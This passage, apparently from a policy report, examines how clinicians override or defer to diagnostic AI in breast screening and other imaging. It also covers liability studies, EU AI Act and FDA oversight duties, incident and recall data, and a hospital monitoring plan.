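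The 22% doesn't show that the 1,800 software flags the panel dismissed included many cancers. The panel presumably recalled the women with the most convincing marks, so the remainder could contain very few. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* notes that the researchers would analyse interval cancers, those found between screenings, once enough time had passed.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used old mammograms from two London screening centres and had the necessary follow-up, with 39 months of records on what happened to each woman. The researchers replaced the second reader's decision with that of Google's software for 45,602 women. Where a centre's rules called for arbitration, two readers reviewed the case and decided together whether to recall the woman.

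The arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. The original screening found 13 of those cancers, another 28 appeared before the next screening, and 52 were found at that screening. A hospital that stopped counting after the original screening would have recorded 13 wrong overrides instead of 93.

But the software had not always found the cancer. Experts had marked where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases. The software had marked the right place in 44 of these, although in 20 of the 44 it had marked other places as well. In four women with more than one cancer, it had found one and missed another. In the other 36 cases, it had recalled a woman who had cancer but marked the wrong place. Tests after a recall might still have found some of those cancers, but an arbitrator who looked at the marked place and saw healthy tissue made a reasonable decision.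 If the log had recorded only "recall" and "no recall", all 93 cases would have looked like the same mistake.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which four radiologists read mammograms that either a person or a program had already marked. The radiologists were more suspicious of the program than of colleagues. They dismissed 13 of its correct findings, but their odds of overturning a wrong first reading were also about twice as high when it came from the program. Telling them who had made the first reading raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. Extra suspicion of software can evidently be useful, but final accuracy was still lower when the program went first (80.8% against 85.0%) because, at the chosen setting, it raised more false alarms than the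 radiologists did.

People also dismiss each other's correct findings. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* examined a Norwegian programme that did not use AI. Women whose mammograms had been discussed and dismissed at a consensus meeting were more likely to develop cancer later than women whose mammograms both readers had passed. Some apparent distrust of software may therefore just be difficulty in judging faint signs.

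### False alarms and workload

Clinicians who see many false alarms have good reason to doubt the next alarm. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* describes a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with software that detects bleeding inside the skull. Only 12 agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and about a third agreed that the extra time spent on them outweighed the software's benefits. Half trusted the software when its result matched their own reading, but only two trusted it when the result differed.

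If they behave as they answered, the software can hardly ever correct them. Their RSR would be high and their RAIR close to zero. But the survey recorded opinions rather than decisions, and a radiologist who claims not to trust an alert may still look at the scan again. Some distrust may also be justified. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, summarises a comparison in which software alone produced about 73 times as many false alarms for brain bleeds as radiologists using it. The figure is second-hand and doesn't show how many bleeds each group missed.

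Workload can lead radiologists to accept or override the system's output, depending on which takes less time. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for mammograms tagged "normal" and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. A tired radiologist can save time by agreeing with a "normal" tag or by rejecting a suspicious finding, since accepting the finding leads to a conference and perhaps a recall.

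Software can also move work from one group of staff to another. In the London study, it almost halved first and second readings, but at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. If the same few senior readers have to do these, the hospital's busiest people will be deciding whether the software is right.

One remedy is to raise the threshold for an alarm. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes a Hungarian service in which software flagged extra cases for a human to review. In the extended pilot, it flagged 11.2% of cases. Before live use, the service chose a stricter setting that its staff could cope with, and the share fell to 7.4%. Over all three phases of the project, the extra reviews found 24 more cancers and led to 70 more recalls. A stricter setting may miss some cancers, but readers who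 have stopped paying attention to the alarms may also miss some.

### Fear of liability

A clinician who rejects an alarm may also have to defend the decision in court. Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports the results for a missed brain bleed.

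| What jurors learned about the software | Sided with the patient |
|---|---:|
| Nothing; the case did not mention AI | Just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and they learned how often its negative results are wrong | One-third |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Jurors thus judged the radiologist more harshly for rejecting a correct alarm than for missing the bleed without any software. A program that missed the same bleed protected the radiologist by a smaller amount, unless the jurors also learned its error rate. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to accept doubtful alarms, since few patients sue over an extra scan. The fear of being sued over an override may be out of proportion, because the experiment covered only overrides that turned out to be wrong, and patients have no reason to sue over correct ones.

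A second experiment by the team suggests that the order of work affects whether jurors blame the radiologist. The experiment used the same invented case, according to Penn State. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors blamed the radiologist who had read the scan once, after the software flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. If one of the two readings comes before the software's result, the hospital also gets the radiologist's first judgement, which it needs for its log. But AJMC (2026) cautions that the study can't predict the outcome of real cases, and that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the software misses the abnormality.

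In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) gave 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians an invented case in which a doctor accepted or rejected a program's advice on a chemotherapy dose and the patient came to harm. All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject advice to give the standard dose than to accept it. American adults, for example, rated rejecting it 4.74 out of 7 and accepting it 5.45. Lay jurors' opinions matter less in Germany because judges there usually rely on court-appointed medical experts.

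That result alone doesn't prove that people judge doctors more harshly for disagreeing with software, because a doctor who rejected the standard dose also departed from normal care. A better test compares two doctors who both gave a non-standard dose, one on the program's advice and one against it. American adults and German physicians judged the doctor who went against the program more harshly. German lay people's judgments of the two doctors did not differ significantly. The case concerned treatment, so the findings may not carry over to a missed diagnosis, but they suggest that court-appointed experts would not necessarily be more forgiving of an override than a jury.

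### Should the clinician always have a veto?

Many people regard the clinician's power to reject a result as the main protection against bad software, and the London study provides strong evidence for this. Before arbitration, when a recall by either the first reader or the software counted as a recall, specificity was 88.2%. Arbitration raised it to 96.8%, sparing about 3,900 women without cancer a recall.

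ScreenTrustCAD also indicates what would happen without a veto. If every woman flagged only by the software had been recalled, recalls would have risen from 1,348 to 3,148, or from 2.5% to 5.7% of all women screened.

People may also notice when software stops working properly in a new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's software was more sensitive than the first human reader on old British mammograms (54.1% against 43.7%), with similar specificity. When the researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care, the data had changed enough that they had to reset its threshold. If the software had been making decisions alone, the unsuitable threshold would have affected patients' care before anyone found the problem.

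The opposing view is that vetoes often make results worse, and that software should make some decisions alone. The London study also supports this view, because arbitration reduced sensitivity from 65.4% to 49.2%. The arbitrators dismissed about 117 cancers that the first reader or the software had flagged, including the 93 on which they overruled the software. Before arbitration, the reader and software together had flagged about a third of the cancers that later appeared between screenings or at the next one, but fewer than one in ten remained flagged afterwards.

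The figures imply that about 33 needless recalls were avoided for each cancer missed. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a recall does and how much a woman gains from an earlier diagnosis, neither of which the study measured. Because the software marked many cancers poorly, the veto looks somewhat better than the ratio suggests.

In the reader study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, whether readers improved on the software depends on the measure. On 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, readers using the software were right in 81.4% of cases, slightly less often than the software alone (82.5%). But they flagged 34 more cancers than the software did, along with 42 more healthy women. Many people would accept the extra false alarms to find those cancers in such a sample. If the same rates held in ordinary screening, however, with five cancers per 1,000 women,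 the readers would flag about 245 more healthy women for each additional cancer.

The case for leaving a decision to software is strongest for mammograms that it rates very unlikely to show cancer. In PRAIM, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the software had tagged "normal" and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. The safety net led to one cancer diagnosis for every 2.7 recalls. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged "normal". The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without software, instead of 17.6%. The recall rate would have been 15% lower than without software and radiologists would have had 57% fewer mammograms to read, but the 20 women with cancer would have been given a normal result.

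Others have since tried this with patients. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study of 31,301 women in which software classed about two-thirds of the examinations as low risk, and no radiologist read those. The researchers concluded that partial automation is feasible. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a simulation of a slightly different approach, in which the software decides only when its confidence is high. The recall rate was almost the same as with two human readers (23.6 against 23.9), and the detection rate was the same (6.6). The article prints these figures as percentages, but they must be rates per 1,000 women.

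The effects of automation depend on how a programme uses the product. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, found that recalls fell by 20% in a Danish programme that introduced AI and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. It attributes such differences to the triage threshold and the way each programme settles disagreements, rather than to the algorithm. A hospital therefore can't assume that another programme's results will hold under its own rules.

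The two positions conflict less when positive findings and low-risk mammograms are considered separately. For positive findings, the evidence favours keeping the clinician's veto, because the software raises too many false alarms to recall women by itself. The veto would be safer if clinicians had to compare the marked region with earlier images, or ask a colleague to look, before dismissing a high-scoring finding. For the lowest-risk screening mammograms, there is a reasonable case for letting software decide alone where the law permits it, provided that radiologists still read a random sample so the hospital can count the cancers the software would miss.

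That case does not extend to thyroid nodules. Li and Wang point out that the reduction in biopsies reported for one prominent thyroid program came from a simulation, and they recommend comparing the existing care pathway with and without AI. Until someone makes that comparison for a program like S-Detect, a clinic has no sound basis for letting it decide alone who needs a biopsy.

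## Meeting legal duties and monitoring after release

When a clinic leaves biopsy decisions to its clinicians, they must be able to check the software, and the images must be good enough to assess. The manufacturer designs the product, but the hospital chooses, trains and supervises its users, so the law has to divide responsibility between the two. Current rules do this fairly clearly for oversight but much less clearly for the images given to the software.

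### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses "provider" for the organisation that puts an AI system on the market and "deployer" for the one that uses it. For CADx, these are usually the manufacturer and the hospital or clinic.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the article on human oversight, requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". High-risk systems include most CADx products. The manufacturer can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

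- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

The duty on automation bias is weak, because a reader can be aware of the bias and still follow wrong results, as physicians with AI training did in the language-model trial. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of wrong results that readers must reject. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers ways to test compliance, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the screen has an override button, but finding out whether readers use it when they should requires something like a seeded-error test.

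*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes responsibility for automation bias as divided asymmetrically. The manufacturer has to make awareness of the bias possible, but the hospital sets each reader's caseload and shift length, both of which affect how carefully readers check.

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the hospital's duties. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the Act.

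| Hospital's duty | Example in a thyroid clinic |
|---|---|
| Use the system according to its instructions | Analyse two planes if the instructions call for them |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Give readers the power to reject a result and the time to look at the frame |
| Ensure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose | Run the program only on the kind of patients and nodules it is meant for |
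| Monitor the system; if use according to the instructions may present a risk, suspend it and inform the manufacturer or distributor and the authorities | Switch the program off if an update makes it call obvious cancers benign |
| Report serious incidents immediately, to the manufacturer first | Send the stored frame and result with the report |
| Keep automatic logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months | Keep them until follow-up ends |

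Keeping logs for six months is not long enough for most diagnostic software. In the London breast-screening study, arbitrators overruled the software on some cancers, and more than half of these were found only at the next screening. By then, a hospital that had deleted its logs after six months could not have checked what the software had marked. An automatic log may also lack the reader's first judgement, so the hospital has to record that separately, within the limits of data protection law.

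Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to tell people when certain systems help to make decisions about them. This duty covers systems listed in Annex III, whereas CADx products are generally high-risk under Annex I. The article therefore may not settle what a hospital must tell patients.

### Dates and medical devices after the Omnibus

Hospitals do not yet have to comply with Article 26. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the Act's requirements.

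| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The duty to promote AI literacy among staff began; the Omnibus has since softened it |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device law makes parts of the Act unnecessary |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 begin to apply to high-risk medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

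An AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this covers the vast majority of such devices but excludes some that manufacturers may certify themselves. Industry groups had asked for device law alone to govern these products. The final Omnibus granted this kind of treatment to machinery but not to medical devices, so manufacturers of AI medical devices must satisfy both device law and AI law.

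The Commission can limit some of the overlap where device law gives equal protection. It could reduce the manufacturer's oversight duties under Article 14, but not the hospital's under Article 26.

Except for products intended for public authorities, those already on the market before August 2028 come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private clinic could use an unchanged program for years with no duties under Article 26. Regulators will have to decide which updates count as significant. The AI models in the German breast-screening software were replaced three times in under two years.

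The European Commission (2025) has separately proposed revising the medical device regulations. St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* that this would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. Under the Act's present wording, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies to Section B products. Hospitals would therefore lose their duty under the Act regarding the images they give the software, unless the new device law replaced it with a similar one.

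The 2028 date may also be hard to meet. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess medical devices, warns that its members may need new authorisation under the AI Act and that the process for getting it might not open until early 2027.

### US guidance on automation bias and the user interface

US rules differ according to what the software analyses. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, software must work with medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let that person independently review the basis for its recommendation. It must also not analyse medical images, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes. S-Detect analyses images, so it is a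 device, but a program that suggests diagnoses from a typed history may qualify.

Two legal summaries differ on how the FDA's guidance now treats automation bias. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA no longer discusses automation bias or time pressure when deciding whether software merely supports a clinician, so more products may escape regulation. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* reports that the FDA still warns that clinicians may rely too heavily on software in urgent decisions, and still regulates software intended for such decisions. Both accounts could be right if the FDA now addresses these concerns under the requirement for independent review, since a clinician with no time cannot review the software's output. A manufacturer whose product is close to the regulatory boundary should check the guidance itself.

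Clinicians who can review the reasoning might not do so. A language model could display a full page of reasons that a busy doctor never reads. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA issued the revised guidance without seeking public comment, although the changes were more than minor, and that the guidance does not specifically mention AI.

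For software that counts as a device, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is more relevant. It has sections on the user interface, risk assessment and performance monitoring, and an appendix on usability testing. Henry and Forton (2026) find its advice on human factors fairly extensive and discuss usability in terms of the "human-AI team", in which people's understanding of the output matters as well as the output itself. But in July 2026 the guidance was still a draft marked "Not for implementation", and even a final version would not bind manufacturers.

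The FDA wrote both guidances for industry and its own staff, so neither sets standards for a hospital's operators. A US hospital that wants such standards has to look to professional rules, its contract with the manufacturer and its own policies.

### Who answers for the person holding the probe?

A manufacturer can instruct operators to freeze two sharp planes, and it can build in a check that rejects blurred ones. Because it does not employ the operators, it cannot decide who scans or give a struggling novice another week of training. The hospital can do both, but the AI Act does not clearly require it to.

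Article 26 requires input data to be "relevant and sufficiently representative", a standard that suits a dataset better than a single image. A blurred image of the right nodule is relevant and may be representative of that clinic's work, so it could meet this requirement. The duty to follow instructions helps only if the instructions are specific. "Use images of adequate quality" leaves the hospital to decide what is adequate. A more useful instruction would be "repeat the scan if any edge of the nodule is outside the frame".

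The article requires competence of the people who oversee the system, who may not be the people who scan. If a nurse takes the images and a doctor elsewhere checks the results, the doctor needs the necessary competence and training, but the article does not mention the nurse's. The AI literacy duty does cover the nurse, because it applies to everyone who operates the system on the hospital's behalf. Since the Omnibus, however, the hospital does not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy, and knowing how AI works is a different skill from finding a nodule.

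Responsibility becomes even less clear when another organisation takes the image. Suppose a village practice photographs moles and sends the pictures to a hospital, which runs the software. The hospital could argue that it has little control over the input because it neither employs the photographer nor owns the camera. The practice could reply that it does not use the software. The hospital still controls whether to analyse each photograph, so it should agree a standard with the practice and decide in advance who calls back a patient whose photograph does not meet it.

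A contract can settle most of this before the first scan.

| Task | Manufacturer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Image standard | States it in terms an operator can check | Confirms that its machines and staff can meet it |
| Operator skill | Reports the training and experience of the operators in its tests | Trains and tests its own operators, and decides who may scan alone |
| Rejected images | Reports how often the gate is wrong | Follows up every patient without a result |
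| Checking results | Supplies realistic wrong results for testing readers | Runs the test and gives readers enough time |
| Updates | Announces them in advance and says what changed | Tests the new version before relying on it |
| Suspected errors | Investigates and reports back | Supplies the image, software version, result and confirmed diagnosis |

### What 943 US incident reports can't show

Hospitals might hope to be warned about unsafe software through MAUDE, the FDA's public database of reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010–2023 to a set of 823 AI devices.

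Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but in their table the four largest product types account for only 82%. Even at 82%, the database contains little about most AI devices. The counts also don't show that the two products were unusually dangerous, because nobody knows how often people used each device, and a conscientious manufacturer may report more problems than a careless one.

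None of the reports gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32%, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 13%. A researcher therefore can't use the database to find out whether a program fails more often in small clinics or with inexperienced staff.

The categories can also mislead. In both reports classed as deaths, nobody had linked the death to the device. In another case, an analysis of blood flow in the heart gave a negative result for a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer traced the mistake to an analyst, but the database records it as an injury under the device. The study that attributed 11 of 266 reports to human input had the same problem, which is one reason to treat its low figure with caution.

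Many failures of diagnostic software never qualify for a report. Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of disease, but only 30 have it. The program is badly calibrated, but no single result proves it, since one in five of these patients would be free of the disease even if the scores were accurate. Clinicians who find a program useless may ignore it, so neither they nor the manufacturer will file a report.

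Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every three months on how their products perform and on changes in where and how people use them. These reports would reveal problems that appear only in data from many patients. But an average across 50 hospitals could hide one clinic with poor scans, and manufacturers can't calculate performance unless hospitals send them confirmed diagnoses.

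### Clinical studies and recalls

Recalls are a clearer sign of trouble than individual reports, though a recall may mean only a correction. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within about 15 months of authorisation.

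| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

After Ren and colleagues allowed for other features of the devices, the difference in recall risk between those with and without a clinical study was much smaller than the two-thirds reduction a buyer might easily infer from the unadjusted figures. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimated the chance of recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty around each figure was far larger than the gap. Devices with no information had an estimated 39% higher hazard of recall than those with a study, but the 95% credible interval ran from 16% lower to 252% higher. The researchers counted this as an association because they required only an 80% probability that the risk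 was higher.

How people used the devices seemed to matter more. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (3.6%). After adjustment, the hazard of recall was 3.3 times as high, with an interval from 0.97 to 10.7. Part of this link may be circular because the researchers took some of the problems from safety notices. Manufacturers issue these notices when they correct a product, so a notice and a recall may describe the same event.

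The most useful finding for a hospital is that 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching problem recorded in either the US database or the collection of safety notices from 18 European countries. A hospital that relied on public warnings would have had none for about half of these products. A missing clinical study is a good reason to question a supplier, but the hospital still needs figures from its own clinic.

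### A monitoring plan for the hospital

The plan below uses five indicators. The thresholds are examples for a hypothetical clinic, whose figures follow. Each hospital should set its own thresholds before release.

| Indicator | Change that triggers action | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images rejected, by site and operator | More than three standard deviations above or below the starting rate | Check the machine, the software version and the mix of patients, then watch the operator scan |
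| Repeat scans on which the software's answer changes | 20 or more in 100, if the usual number is 10 | Compare the stored videos; require a second plane in the meantime |
| Agreement between reader and software | Readers give way in ten percentage points more of their disagreements | Run a seeded-error test |
| Wrong overrides | Any dismissed cancer, or more wrong overrides than right ones in 100 confirmed cases | Review the images and the reasons that clinicians gave |
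| Missed diagnoses | Every case; two with the same cause | Trace the error; stop using the software for that kind of case until someone has fixed it |

**Rejected images.** If the usual rejection rate is *p* and someone takes *n* images, chance alone will nearly always keep the rate within

*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For a usual rate of 8%, the limits are as follows.

| Images counted | Lower limit | Upper limit |
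|---|---:|---:|
| One operator in a month (40) | None | 20.9% |
| One operator in three months (120) | 0.6% | 15.4% |
| Whole site in a month (400) | 3.9% | 12.1% |

An operator whose rate doubled to 16% would usually stay within the monthly limit but exceed the three-month limit about half the time. Narrower limits would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms. With limits of two standard deviations, a hospital that checked 20 operators every month would investigate about one of them each month because of chance variation alone. With limits of three standard deviations, this would happen roughly once every year and a half.

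A sharp fall also needs investigation, because it does not always mean the images are better. The hospital should keep the original baseline until it has a good reason to change it. If it recalculates the baseline every month, a slow decline will shift the limits too and never set off an alarm.

For ultrasound, a second operator could rescan one patient in 20 without seeing the first result. If the software's answer usually differs between the two scans in 10% of pairs, chance alone would produce 20 or more differences in only about one in 500 sets of 100 pairs. The hospital should also record how many attempts each operator needs, since a rising number may be the first sign of a worn probe or a rushed clinic. An X-ray department can avoid repeat exposures by having a second person prepare the stored image for analysis.

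The hospital needs to measure agreement between readers and software before and after the readers see the software's result. Suppose they agree on 85 of 100 nodules before and 89 after. Six months later, the figures are 85 and 97, so readers now give way in 12 of 15 disagreements, up from four. They may have learned that the software is usually right, or they may have stopped checking, and the hospital can use a seeded-error test to find out which. If agreement before the result had instead fallen from 85 to 75, automation bias could not be the direct cause, and the hospital should look for changes in the software, images, patients or staff. It should wait for about 200 disagreements in each period before acting on a ten-point change, because smaller samples often vary that much by chance.

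The hospital should judge each group of clinicians' overrides after the same length of follow-up, say 12 months. Otherwise recent overrides will look better than older ones only because fewer cancers have had time to appear. If wrong overrides outnumber right ones, the hospital should check whether the wrong ones led mostly to needless biopsies or to missed cancers before telling clinicians to override less.

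**Missed diagnoses** are the outcome that matters most, but a change in their rate takes time to detect. Suppose a clinic normally misses four cancers a year. Chance alone would produce eight or more in about one year in 20, so a single bad year proves little. If the true rate doubles to eight and the clinic acts only when it reaches nine, it has only a 41% chance of noticing the change in a given year. It should therefore examine every missed cancer individually. Its search for missed cancers should include patients whose images the gate rejected and those on whom the reader and software agreed.

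Detecting a sudden fault requires a faster check than any of these counts. After each software update, the hospital can rerun a fixed set of stored images with known diagnoses and review every result that changes. Stored images cannot reveal the effect of a new scanner or scanning protocol, so checking for that requires new scans, such as repeated scans of a phantom.

The hospital also has to decide in advance who may switch the software off, and make sure a junior reader who finds a fault in the evening knows whom to call. The department should practise working without the software, perhaps for one morning a month. If staff can no longer finish a list of cases unaided, they will be reluctant to suspend the program even with good evidence that it is unsafe.
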